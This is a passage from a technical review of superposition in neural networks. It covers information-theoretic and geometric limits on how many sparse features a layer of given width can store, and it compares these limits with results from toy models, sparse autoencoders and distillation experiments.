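An entropy calculation extends the argument to any number of features. Let each of n independent features be zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise take a value that needs H bits to write down. Reporting one feature takes H_b(p) bits to say whether it is active, where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and H more bits if it is. The average is H_b(p) + pH bits per feature. If each dimension of the layer also carries H bits, then m dimensions carry mH bits. Setting mH equal to n(H_b(p) + pH) gives the number of dimensions per feature that Marshall and Kirchner predict for an optimal code:

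R = m/n = p + H_b(p)/H.

With H = 16, R is 0.129 at p = 0.1 and 0.015 at p = 0.01. A layer of width 1,000 could then represent about 7,700 features with p = 0.1 or 66,000 with p = 0.01. In both cases, roughly 700 features are active at once, not far below the number of dimensions. When H is very large, R approaches p, so the layer needs about one dimension per active feature and almost none to record which features are active.

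That last approximation holds only when H is large compared with log₂(1/p). At p = 0.01 and H = 16, recording which features are active takes up a third of the capacity. At H = 4, it takes up two thirds, and R doubles to 0.030.

The formula rests on several assumptions, some of them strong. Marshall and Kirchner assume that a dimension has the same precision as an active feature. At p = 0.1, R rises from 0.129 to 0.52 if features need 16 bits but a dimension carries only 4, and falls to 0.054 if features need 4 bits and a dimension carries 16. The formula also gives every bit of a feature's value equal weight, although losing the last few bits adds little to the loss of a network trained on squared error.

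The layer has no noise either. Under the dropout capacity that Marshall and Kirchner derive, dropping a fraction D of the neurons would multiply the required width by 1/(1 − D), even with ideal error correction. Dropping 20% of them would raise the requirement from 0.129 to 0.162.

The formula is also less reliable for small layers, because entropy is an average over inputs, while the width is the same for every input. With 20 features at p = 0.1, the formula gives 2.6 dimensions. But three or more features are active on 32% of inputs, and three 16-bit values alone would fill three dimensions. With thousands of features, the number of active features varies much less relative to its mean, so the average is a reasonable guide to the width needed.

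Finally, the formula allows any encoder and decoder, however complex. Marshall and Kirchner describe a task in which a network receives a prime, a base and an exponent, and outputs the base raised to the exponent, modulo the prime. An optimal code for this task keeps only the output. Recovering the exponent from that code means solving the discrete logarithm problem, so no efficient decoder can do it if the problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. R is therefore best read as a lower limit on width, and practical decoders may need much more. Only experiments can show whether trained toy models come close to R.

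### Why width alone sets no limit

How many features can share a dimension depends mostly on the assumption about precision. Suppose the layer of width 1 stores h = x₁ + 2x₂ instead of x₁ − x₂. The four combinations of the two features now give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a suitable decoder recovers both features without error at any p. Sixteen on-or-off features fit into one dimension in the same way, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32,768.

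The obstacle is that h must now take 65,536 distinguishable values. If the activation has to stay between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are 0.00003 apart, and an error of half that size can change many features at once. The feature with weight 1 also switches between on and off from each value of h to the next, so a simple decoder cannot read it. Vompa makes a similar point about a layer that stores a list of the active features and their values. The list is very compact, but a small error in one entry turns it into the entry for a different feature, whereas a small error in a sum of feature directions changes each reading only slightly.

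Once the noise is known, a layer's width limits how much information it can carry. With Gaussian noise, a dimension needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4 billion to carry 16 bits. At a ratio of 15 it carries 2 bits, which is enough in principle for four on-or-off features that are each on with probability 0.1, or 24 that are each on with probability 0.01.

Information dimension also gives width a meaning without requiring a choice of precision. This quantity, which *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) attributes to Alfréd Rényi, measures how fast a variable's entropy grows as we record it in finer steps. Halving the step adds one bit for a continuous coordinate, but only p bits on average for a sparse continuous feature, because the extra bit is needed only when the feature is active. The feature's information dimension is therefore p, the value R approaches when H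 is large.

According to *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes* (2017), this quantity is a lower bound on the number of measurements per variable needed for lossless recovery by a Lipschitz-continuous decoder. When the input to such a decoder changes, its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. This excludes decoders that extract many continuous values from the digits of one number, because a tiny change in the activation can then produce a large change in the decoded features.

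### What overlap costs a linear decoder

Geometry imposes a cost of its own. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, with n > m, the Welch bound states that

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

The bound follows from the n × n table of dot products between the directions. The table's diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when those m eigenvalues are equal, which makes it at least n²/m. This sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. The diagonal contributes n, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least n²/m − n.

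Five directions in a plane must have a total squared overlap of at least 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and the regular pentagon attains this minimum. When n directions share m dimensions, with n much larger than m and the overlap spread evenly, each pair has a squared overlap of about 1/m. A typical overlap is then about 1/√m, or 0.025 in 1,600 dimensions.

If the five features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, reading each along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5, which is worse than the error of 5 from always guessing the mean. According to Shi and colleagues, the best linear decoder reduces the error to n − m = 5 − 2 = 3. For the pentagon, this decoder shrinks every reading to two fifths of its value. Keeping two features exactly and dropping the other three also gives an error of 3. No linear decoder can do better for uncorrelated features of equal variance, however sparse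 they are. The R² of 1/2 for two features in one dimension is the smallest case of this limit.

A linear reading can still be useful when a threshold follows it. Suppose a layer of width 1,600 represents a million features in random directions, and ten of them are active with value 1. The reading of an absent feature is the sum of ten random overlaps, with a typical size of 0.08. Over a million features, the squares of these small errors add up to about 6,250, compared with 10 for a decoder that always reports 0. But the readings of the active features are all close to 1, so a threshold at 0.5 identifies exactly the ten active features on more than 999 inputs in 1,000.

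The variances of noise and interference add in such a layer, so a noisier layer can have fewer features active at once for the same error. If the typical error of a reading must stay below 0.1, a noiseless layer of width 1,600 can have 16 features active at once. With noise of standard deviation 0.08 in each coordinate, it can have five. Vompa calls this tradeoff "budget borrowing".

### Most active sets, or all of them

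The threshold would still fail for some sets of ten active features. For any absent feature, the ten directions that overlap most with its own each overlap by about 0.11. If exactly those ten features are active, the absent feature's readout is about 1.1, and the decoder counts it as active. The width a layer needs therefore depends on whether the decoder has to work for most sets of active features or for every set.

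Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the width needed for one fixed linear readout to recover every feature's value to within ε whenever at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1. Keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough, since k overlaps then add up to less than ε. Random overlaps shrink only as 1/√m, where m is the width, so making them k times smaller takes k² times the width. The resulting code needs a width of order k² log n for n features.

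Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement can do much better, because the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). The proof starts from a theorem of Noga Alon, which implies that a low-rank table of readings with ones on the diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. They apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of the features, which shows that interfering pairs are common. Some feature must then receive interference above ε/k from at least 2k others. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so activating them together produces an error larger than ε.

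This bound still holds if the readout adds a bias and a ReLU. These operations preserve the order of the readings, so they can separate "on" from "off" only if a threshold on the original linear reading could already do so. The bound also holds if the network uses separate vectors to write and read features, although this allows more arrangements of the feature directions. Garg and colleagues construct codes in which all the feature directions nearly coincide, yet each is almost perpendicular to the vectors that read the other features. Feature dimensionality depends only on the feature directions, so it would greatly overstate the interference in such a code.

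For most sets of active features, the error is far smaller. With random directions, the k overlaps in a reading have random signs and partly cancel, so the error grows with √(k/m) instead of k/√m. Vompa proved that for any given active set, a width of order k log n suffices with high probability. In simulations with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions, the failure rate of the linear readout closely matched a Gaussian estimate once failures were rare.

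Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, found the same split for on-or-off features and a ReLU decoder. When the directions are well spread, the decoder exactly identifies a random active set of up to about m/log n features. They guarantee that it works for every active set only up to about √m features. Vompa's result is for random directions, and a trained network may arrange its directions better or worse.

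### What a stronger decoder can do

A decoder that relies on few features being active can avoid the quadratic penalty altogether. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. If red, green and blue point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, dark red, with components (1/3, 0, 0), and salmon, with components (1, 2/3, 2/3), have the same activation vector, so no decoder can distinguish them. But if every colour contains at most two of the three components, each activation vector corresponds to only one colour.

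A single linear map with a ReLU still gets some of these colours wrong. If red and green are both 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the smallest reading from all three and multiplying by 2/3 gives 1, 1 and 0, which is correct. But this decoder has to compare the readings before it can correct any of them.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, does the same on a large scale. Given the activation vector and the feature directions, the decoder searches for the feature values with the smallest total absolute size that reproduce the vector. For suitable encoders, including random ones, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough for this search to recover the values of all n features exactly whenever at most k are active. Specifying which k features are active also takes k log(n/k) bits, up to a constant factor. Compressed sensing therefore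 comes close to the entropy limit when each dimension carries only a few bits.

The table compares these demands for a million features with ten active.

| Decoder and demand | Width needed | For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any decoder, 16 bits per dimension and per active value (Marshall and Kirchner) | nR, with p = k/n | 21 |
| Sparse optimisation, every active set | order k log(n/k) | 115 times a constant |
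| One linear readout, a given active set with 99% probability, error below 0.5 (Vompa) | order k log n | about 1,530 suffice |
| One linear readout, every active set, error below 0.5 (Garg and colleagues) | order k² log n | about 22,000 suffice |

Adding features requires little extra width in every row. Going from a million features to a billion raises the two linear figures by only 36% and 50%. Width depends much more on k, the number of features active at once. Doubling k doubles the third figure and quadruples the fourth. The number of features a layer can hold is therefore a poor summary of its capacity unless it is given with the number that can be active at once.

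The row that applies to a trained network depends on what comes after the layer. The next layer begins with one linear map and a nonlinearity, so it can use the features immediately only if they meet the conditions for a linear readout. The next layer also has far fewer neurons than there are features, and computing with features that share dimensions requires more neurons than storing them.

Several layers together could decode more than one layer can. Vompa notes that transformers, the architecture of most language models, can in principle carry out iterative sparse decoding. A language model might then pack features more densely than a sparse autoencoder can read. Sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for finding features, are networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse combinations of learned directions, and they usually read features in one step. *From superposition to sparse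 codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that such one-step encoders do not recover features as well as compressed sensing allows.

### Which features get a share

The calculations so far treat all features alike. When features differ in importance, a layer has to divide its width among them. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) derived the rule for this in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, where they call feature dimensionality "capacity". At the optimum, a small increase in capacity reduces the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fractional share. A feature gets a whole dimension if adding capacity still reduces the loss by more than that amount when its share reaches 1. It gets none if even the first small increase would reduce the loss by less. The same principle applies when dividing power among noisy components.

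Splitting a dimension between two features makes sense when each increase in a feature's share adds less benefit than the one before. If each increase adds more, the layer does better to give one feature the whole dimension and the other nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a small network that has to compute Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, with fewer squaring neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis κ, the average of x⁴, measures how much of the variance comes from rare, large values, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian variable. The expected loss is

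(κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

The part with κ penalises representing a feature at the wrong strength, and the rest penalises interference. A higher kurtosis makes interference relatively cheaper. For κ > 3, the best share for feature i is

D_i = ((κ − 1)v_i/λ − 2)/(κ − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is the constant that makes the shares add up to the width. For κ ≤ 3, the best code simply gives whole dimensions to the most important features.

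Sparsity raises the kurtosis κ. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, κ = 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p < 0.6. Suppose three such features have importances 3, 1 and 0.5, and the layer has two dimensions. At p = 0.8, the features get 1, 1 and 0 dimensions. At p = 0.1, they get 1, 0.71 and 0.29. At p = 0.01, they get 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so the two features that share a dimension divide it almost exactly in proportion to their importance.

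The kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic network. A feature that is on with probability p and otherwise off has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which exceeds 3 only when p is below 0.21 or above 0.79. But with a ReLU readout, two such features benefit from sharing one dimension even at p = 0.3, where the kurtosis is 1.8. Sharing gives an error of 0.18, compared with 0.21 for keeping one feature and guessing the average of the other. The rule of equal marginal benefit is more general, because its derivation requires only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that every division of the width can be achieved by some set of directions.

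The rule determines how much of a dimension each feature gets, but not how the features' directions are arranged. Scherlis and colleagues proved that a code uses its full width only if its directions fall into mutually perpendicular groups, with the shares in each group adding up to a whole number. For example, six equally important features in three dimensions get half a dimension each. They can form three antipodal pairs, or a single group whose directions lie along the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron. In a pair, each feature interferes with only one other, and for nonnegative features a ReLU removes the interference unless both are active. In the icosahedron, each feature overlaps with all five others with magnitude 0.45. Some of these overlaps must be positive, because at most four directions in three dimensions can all have negative overlaps with one another.

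## Do trained toy models share dimensions as predicted?

The theory describes the best way to share a layer's dimensions, though sometimes several arrangements are equally good. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and it may not reach an optimal arrangement. Elhage and colleagues used toy models to test whether it does.

### Copying features through a bottleneck

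The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network has to reproduce x after passing it through a layer of width m:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions w_i. The decoder is "tied" to the encoder, which means that it reads feature i by projecting h onto the same vector w_i that wrote it. It then adds a bias b_i and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

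L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The bias has two uses. For a feature that the network doesn't store, a positive bias outputs the feature's average value. For a feature that shares dimensions, a negative bias removes small positive interference. This also shrinks the correct reading, so the network makes w_i slightly longer to compensate.

Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions keeps only the m most important features, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the result depends on p, the probability that a feature is active. Elhage and colleagues show this with five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When every feature is always active, the two most important features each get their own dimension. At p = 0.2, the four most important form two antipodal pairs and the fifth is not represented. At p = 0.1, all five form a pentagon. In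 a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features start sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones do so as p falls further.

The shapes come from inputs with a single active feature, which account for most of the loss when features are very rare. On these inputs, the ReLU removes the error from negative overlaps between features, so only positive overlaps add to the loss. Training then resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another.

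### Where sharing begins

To find when sharing starts, Elhage and colleagues reduced the model to two features and one dimension. They gave the first feature an importance of 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks and averaged the results of all but the one with the highest loss. The resulting phase diagram has three regions with sharp boundaries, in which the second feature is not represented, shares the dimension with the first, or occupies it alone.

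They compared this map with the exact losses of three fixed codes, W = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The boundary is easy to work out for weights of this size. Dropping a feature of importance v and guessing its average costs v(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, and then each reading is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average square of that smaller value is 1/6, so sharing costs (1 + v)p²/6 in total. For v ≤ 1, it is therefore better than dropping the second feature when

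p < 2v/(1 + 2.5v).

Two equally important features should share a dimension when p, the probability that each is active, is below 0.57. If the second feature's relative importance, v, is 0.1, p must be below 0.16. Under the same rules, on-or-off features of equal importance had to be rarer, with p below 1/3, because both values are lost completely when both features are active. When v exceeds 1, the features swap roles, so the threshold for v = 10 is again 0.16. Above that threshold, the second feature displaces the first.

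At each boundary, the loss curves of two different codes cross, so the best directions jump from one code to the other instead of turning gradually. With three features in two dimensions, the first two can also share one dimension while the extra feature occupies the other alone.

### Why the shares stick at certain fractions

In their main experiment on equally important features, Elhage and colleagues used n = 400 and m = 30. A stored feature has a vector of length about 1 and a dropped one a length of about 0, so the sum of squared lengths, ‖W‖², roughly counts the stored features. The average number of dimensions per stored feature is then

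D* = m/‖W‖².

As the probability p that a feature is active fell, the number of dimensions per feature, D*, plateaued at 1 and again at 1/2. At the 1/2 plateau, which covered a wide range of sparsities, the features formed antipodal pairs. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at more than these two values.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of each feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
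| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Some plausible fractions, such as 3/5, are missing from the data. Five features in three dimensions could form a triangular bipyramid (two pyramids joined at the base), with an average share of 3/5. But this shape consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it, so its features have shares of 2/3 and 1/2. This agrees with Scherlis and colleagues' result that an efficient code splits into perpendicular groups, each filling a whole number of dimensions. Their rule of equal marginal benefit also explains why many features have shares of exactly 0 or 1.

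Perpendicular groups also explain why the argument about a single active feature still works when many features in a layer are active. With 400 features at p = 0.05, about 20 are active at once. But features in different groups don't interfere, and two or more members of the same pentagon are active on only 2.3% of inputs.

Training doesn't always find the best geometry. With two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss, because gradient descent has trouble moving between geometries. They also thought there was a good chance that the neat geometries were partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

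### Does the entropy formula fit the curve?

Marshall and Kirchner plotted their formula for an optimal code, R = p + H_b(p)/H, over the D* curve from this experiment. They call the fit good but give no measure of it. They attribute the deviations to the plateaus, where the network learns a robust but suboptimal code.

When features are dense, the formula and the data both give one dimension per feature, and both values fall as features become rarer. On a plateau, the two must disagree almost everywhere, because R keeps falling while D* stays flat. With H = 16, R equals 1/2 only at p = 0.44. The five-feature networks give an idea of how large the gap can be.

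| p | Trained arrangement | Dimensions per stored feature | R at H = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Two features at right angles | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Two antipodal pairs | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | Pentagon | 0.4 | 0.129 |

At p = 0.2, the network uses twice as many dimensions per feature as the formula gives, even though a fifth feature was available. The gap at p = 0.1 is less informative, because the network had already stored all five features and couldn't go below 0.4 dimensions per feature. The larger experiment has a similar limit. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, D* can't fall much below 0.075. R reaches that value at p = 0.056, so the curve can't test the formula for rarer features.

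R and D* also measure different things. R assumes that a decoder can recover every value to H bits, while D* counts a feature as stored if its vector is long enough, however badly the decoder reads it. If the trained network recovered each stored feature exactly, D* could never be below R. The network doesn't do this, so the curve could touch R even if the code were far from optimal.

The fit is weak evidence for the entropy formula. Doubling H from 16 to 32 bits only lowers R from 0.129 to 0.115 at p = 0.1, and any theory in which the number of stored features grows roughly as 1/p would produce a similar curve. A better test would vary something that changes the entropy formula's prediction but not those of competing theories, such as the precision of the hidden activations. Rounding them more coarsely should increase the required width by a predictable amount.

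### From some features to all of them

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model with up to 65,536 features and widths from 10 to 16,384. They made all features equally important. They drew active values uniformly from 0 to 2, which only changes the scale. Their main experiments used n = 10,000 features, with an average of E = 50 active on each input, so p = 0.005.

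In narrow layers, some features have vectors of length about 1 and the rest have vectors of length almost 0, although all the features are statistically identical. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. The layer always stores more features than it has dimensions, so it is in superposition even when it leaves some features out. As the width m grows, fewer features are left out, until at a critical width all the features have vectors of about the same length. The loss falls slowly with width until this point, then roughly as 1/m.

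The explanation compares two costs. Dropping a feature costs about its variance, whatever the width. Storing it exposes it to interference, which grows with the number of other stored features that are active and shrinks with the width. Guo and colleagues treat this interference as Gaussian noise with the smallest variance that the Welch bound allows. In large layers where few of the features are active, and with their distribution of values, the average error of a feature when all are stored, as a fraction of its variance, comes to about

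E ln(n/E)/(2m).

This fraction reaches 1 at m = ½E ln(n/E), where storing everything is no better than storing nothing. At that width the best code stores half of the features, which by the same approximation lowers the total loss to three quarters of what either extreme would give. The critical width is twice as large:

m* = E ln(n/E).

The factor of two arises because a newly stored feature also interferes with the features already there. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, m* is about 265. Guo and colleagues treat their trained networks as fully representing the features at widths of 350 and above. The formula holds only up to a constant factor, and it wrongly predicts that m* rises when active values vary more in strength. In the experiments m* fell, as the full theory predicts when solved numerically.

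The predicted dependence on sparsity was more accurate. Below the critical width, doubling E about doubles the loss, since most of the loss comes from dropped features. Well above that width, doubling E almost quadruples the loss, because there are twice as many active features and each has twice as much interference.

### Why 78 dimensions and 265 are both right

For the same 10,000 features, the entropy formula gives only 78 dimensions at H = 16. An average input contains 454 bits about which features are active and 800 bits about their values, and 78 dimensions of 16 bits each can hold the total.

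The entropy formula gives the smallest width at which some decoder, of any complexity, could recover every value to 16 bits. Guo and colleagues' formula gives the critical width, at which a network with a one-step ReLU decoder reduces its squared error by giving every feature a vector. Their formula doesn't require accurate recovery, and the average error at the critical width is still about half of a feature's variance.

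| Requirement, for n = 10,000 and E = 50 | Width |
| --- | --- |
| Exact 16-bit values, any decoder (Marshall and Kirchner) | 78 |
| Storing every feature is no better than storing none (Guo and colleagues' formula) | 132 |
| Storing every feature is best (Guo and colleagues' formula) | 265 |
| Trained networks that store every feature (Guo and colleagues) | 350 and above |
| Average error down to 10% of the variance (Guo and colleagues' formula) | about 1,200 |

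These trained networks are therefore far from efficient by the standard of information theory. An ideal code that tolerated an error of 10% would need even fewer than 78 dimensions. The networks look efficient only given the limits of their decoder, which has to read each feature with one projection and a threshold.

The form of the critical width is also weak evidence for any one theory, because the term E log(n/E) appears in both the entropy formula and the width that compressed sensing requires. The entropy formula would also give 265 dimensions if active values and dimensions had a precision of about 2.1 bits instead of 16. To tell the theories apart, an experiment has to measure how accurately the network recovers the features as well as how many it stores.

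### More room for frequent features

Efficient coding also predicts how a layer should divide its width among unequal features. Elhage and colleagues tested this on the pentagon, in which each feature was active 5% of the time. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, giving it more room. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. At about 2.5 times rarer, the layer stopped representing it, and the other four abruptly formed two antipodal pairs.

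Guo and colleagues found the same tendency among 10,000 features whose frequencies followed a power law. In narrow layers, the network mostly dropped the rare features, much as a noisy linear encoder drops its weakest components. As the frequencies become more unequal, the loss falls, but the critical width rises because the rarest features are worth storing only in a wide layer.

To measure each feature's share, they used its leverage,

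h_i = ŵ_iᵀ(Σŵⱼŵⱼᵀ)⁻¹ŵ_i,

where the ŵⱼ are the stored feature directions scaled to length one. Leverage is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, and the leverages of all features add up to the width. The variance of the interference on feature i is proportional to 1/h_i. In the trained networks, more frequent features had more leverage and therefore less interference. They also had slightly shorter vectors and less negative biases, because they needed less filtering.

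Guo and colleagues' theory predicted the direction of each of these changes but overestimated their size. It assumes small differences in frequency, while in the test the most frequent feature was active five times as often as the average. When frequencies are very unequal, features no longer divide clearly into stored and dropped, because their lengths vary continuously from one feature to the next.

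### How much of this does training have to learn?

The feature directions in Guo and colleagues' networks came close to the Welch bound, the lowest total interference that geometry allows. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) showed in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that random directions also come close to it, so this result is not strong evidence of an efficient code. They measured the interference left by the best linear readout and divided it by the lowest possible value. Seven random codes had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The ratio depends only on how evenly the features share leverage, and in random codes they share it almost equally.

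A control experiment by Guo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They froze the feature directions at random values and trained only one length and one bias, shared by all features. As the layer widened, this network's loss followed the same trend as the fully trained network's. The network with frozen directions had no transition because it couldn't drop features, but most of the benefit of a wider layer didn't depend on learning the feature directions.

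In wider layers, training made large positive errors rarer than a Gaussian with the same variance would produce, whereas random interference is symmetric around zero. Only positive errors get through the ReLU, so this change in the distribution's shape lowered the loss even though the variance was already as small as possible. This asymmetry is better evidence of learned efficiency than closeness to the bound.

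Borobia and colleagues also applied their ratio to 24 released sparse autoencoders and 16 weight matrices from a trained model. All 40 had more interference than random codes of the same shape, with ratios from 1.006 to 1.20. When they trained autoencoders on a copy of a model with random weights, the ratio fell to between 1.004 and 1.007. The uneven sharing therefore comes from what the model has learned. Efficient coding predicts unequal shares for features of unequal frequency and importance, but the ratio alone can't show whether the larger shares go to the features the theory predicts.

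The choice of loss function mattered even more. In controlled experiments, small networks trained on squared error had ratios between 19 and 32, while those trained on the fourth power of the error had a ratio of 1.0002. A fourth-power loss mainly penalizes the largest errors, so it plausibly protects the features with the smallest shares. A network that nearly drops some features would have a very high ratio, since each feature contributes 1/h_i to the ratio.

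### Does the loss of language models follow their width?

Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore that the loss of open-source language models is inversely proportional to their width. The toy model's loss follows the same pattern above its critical width, which suggests that language models allocate at least some capacity to nearly all of their features.

This is weaker support for efficient coding than it may seem. Frozen random directions also produce an error proportional to 1/m, so the slope doesn't show that a model gives more room to more important features. Language models also train on a different loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text, and Guo and colleagues say their theory has yet to be verified for other losses and architectures. The theory's more distinctive prediction, that the loss grows almost as the square of the number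 of active features, is hard to test on language models because nobody knows that number.

### Squeezing a language model into narrower ones

Sarkar and Deka (2026) tried to estimate it in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Students below a certain size usually stop improving at some loss, called the floor, however long they train. Sarkar and Deka attribute the floor to features that don't fit in the student. They assume that a layer of width m can hold m/(p ln(1/p)) features, the same rule as Guo and colleagues' critical width, and that the student drops the least important features first.

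Sarkar and Deka first tested the rule on 48 versions of the toy model. The predicted floors had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured ones but were systematically too high. The paper also reports a median accuracy above 93% and a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so the predicted ranking of the floors is more trustworthy than their predicted sizes. The rule also fails for dense features. At p = 0.5 it allows 2.9 features per dimension, which is more than the toy model achieves even with antipodal pairs.

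For the language model, they trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. In the middle layer, they counted 28,665 features, of which about 218 were active at a time. The rule gives a critical width of 1,065 for these counts, just above the model's actual width. The entropy formula at H = 16 gives about 334, so by this estimate too, the model's width is much closer to what a simple decoder needs than to the information limit.

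But the counts depend heavily on the method. The autoencoder had room for only 32,768 features and used most of them, so a larger one might well have found more. Its sparsity penalty also affects how many features are active. And a one-step autoencoder was unlikely to find a code that needs a stronger decoder. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. For an earlier layer, Sarkar and Deka give the number of active features as about 7,400 in one place and 235 in another. The smaller number gives a critical width of 1,147, while the larger would give more than 10,000.

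They then trained five students with the same number of layers as the teacher. The loss is the divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

| Student width | Features it should hold | Predicted loss from dropped features | Measured loss (nats per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
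| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The predictions rank the losses correctly, but the measured losses aren't proportional to the predicted ones. Even the student as wide as its teacher ended with a loss of 0.586. Sarkar and Deka treat this as a separate baseline that doesn't depend on width. Multiplying the predictions by 8.97 and adding a constant of 0.623 accounts for 99.3% of the variance in the measured losses.

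A close fit isn't surprising with five points and two adjustable numbers. Sarkar and Deka also fitted a plain power law, in which the loss falls as width to the power −0.47 towards a constant of 0.13. It fits slightly better, but has one more adjustable number. Under the power law, width still accounts for most of the loss at 1,024, whereas under the feature theory it accounts for almost none. The narrower students also had far fewer parameters, with 18 million at width 128 and 405 million at width 1,024, so their floors may partly reflect a lack of parameters for computing rather than a lack of room for features.

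Finally, Sarkar and Deka checked whether the students had lost anything recognisable. They trained linear classifiers to detect six properties of a text from the middle layer, such as whether it was in French or about sports. At width 128, where 88% of the features should be missing, accuracy changed by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. For French, it fell from 99.4% to 98.9%. They suggest that hundreds of fine-grained features support each broad property and that enough of the important ones survive. This is plausible, but the results could be the same even if the theory were wrong about which features are dropped. A direct test would check whether individual features disappear from the students in order of importance as the width shrinks.

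## How many dimensions does one continuous quantity need?

Each feature in the toy models has one direction, and a linear encoder never gives a component more than one dimension. A nonlinear encoder can place a single quantity, such as a position or a date, along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Bending the curve makes small errors smaller but creates a risk of large ones, so efficient coding predicts that the right amount of bending depends on the noise.

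### A number as a point on a curve

*Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) treplain a transmitter as a map from messages to points in a signal space. If the message is one number and the signal has r coordinates, the map turns a line into a curve in r dimensions. Noise shifts the point, and the receiver decodes it as the nearest point on the curve.

Repeating the number on every coordinate produces a straight diagonal. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, the diagonal has length √r, and noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate causes an error of σ/√r, the same as averaging r copies. A bent curve can be longer. One of Shannon's examples follows a quarter circle from one axis to the next, then another to the axis after that, so its length grows roughly in proportion to r instead of √r. A curve that winds back and forth to fill the space can be much longer still.

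Suppose the number runs from 0 to 1 and moves at constant speed along a curve of length L. Noise along the curve changes the decoded number by about σ/L. Noise across the curve has no effect unless it pushes the point more than halfway towards another stretch of the curve, at distance d, in which case the decoder jumps to the wrong stretch. With Gaussian noise, the mean squared error is roughly

(σ/L)² + K Q(d/2σ) J²,

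where K is the average number of neighbouring stretches, Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z, and J is the typical size of a jump. Lengthening the curve reduces σ/L, but in a space of fixed size it also reduces d, and Q rises very steeply as d shrinks.

The table compares the diagonal of a unit square with a curve that crosses the square five times. The crossings are a quarter apart, and the curve has length 6, including the pieces that join them.

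| Noise σ | Error on the diagonal | Error on the winding curve | Chance of a jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.003 | under one in a billion |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.096 | 17% |

At σ = 0.05, jumps are rare but cause most of the squared error, because a typical jump covers almost a quarter of the range. Shannon pointed out that any code that fully exploits extra dimensions has a threshold like this. The best curve therefore depends on the noise. By the same formula, seven passes are best at σ = 0.02 and two at σ = 0.1.

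In r dimensions, a curve whose stretches stay a distance cσ apart can have a length of about 1/(cσ)^(r−1), which gives an error of

ε ≈ σ(cσ)^(r−1).

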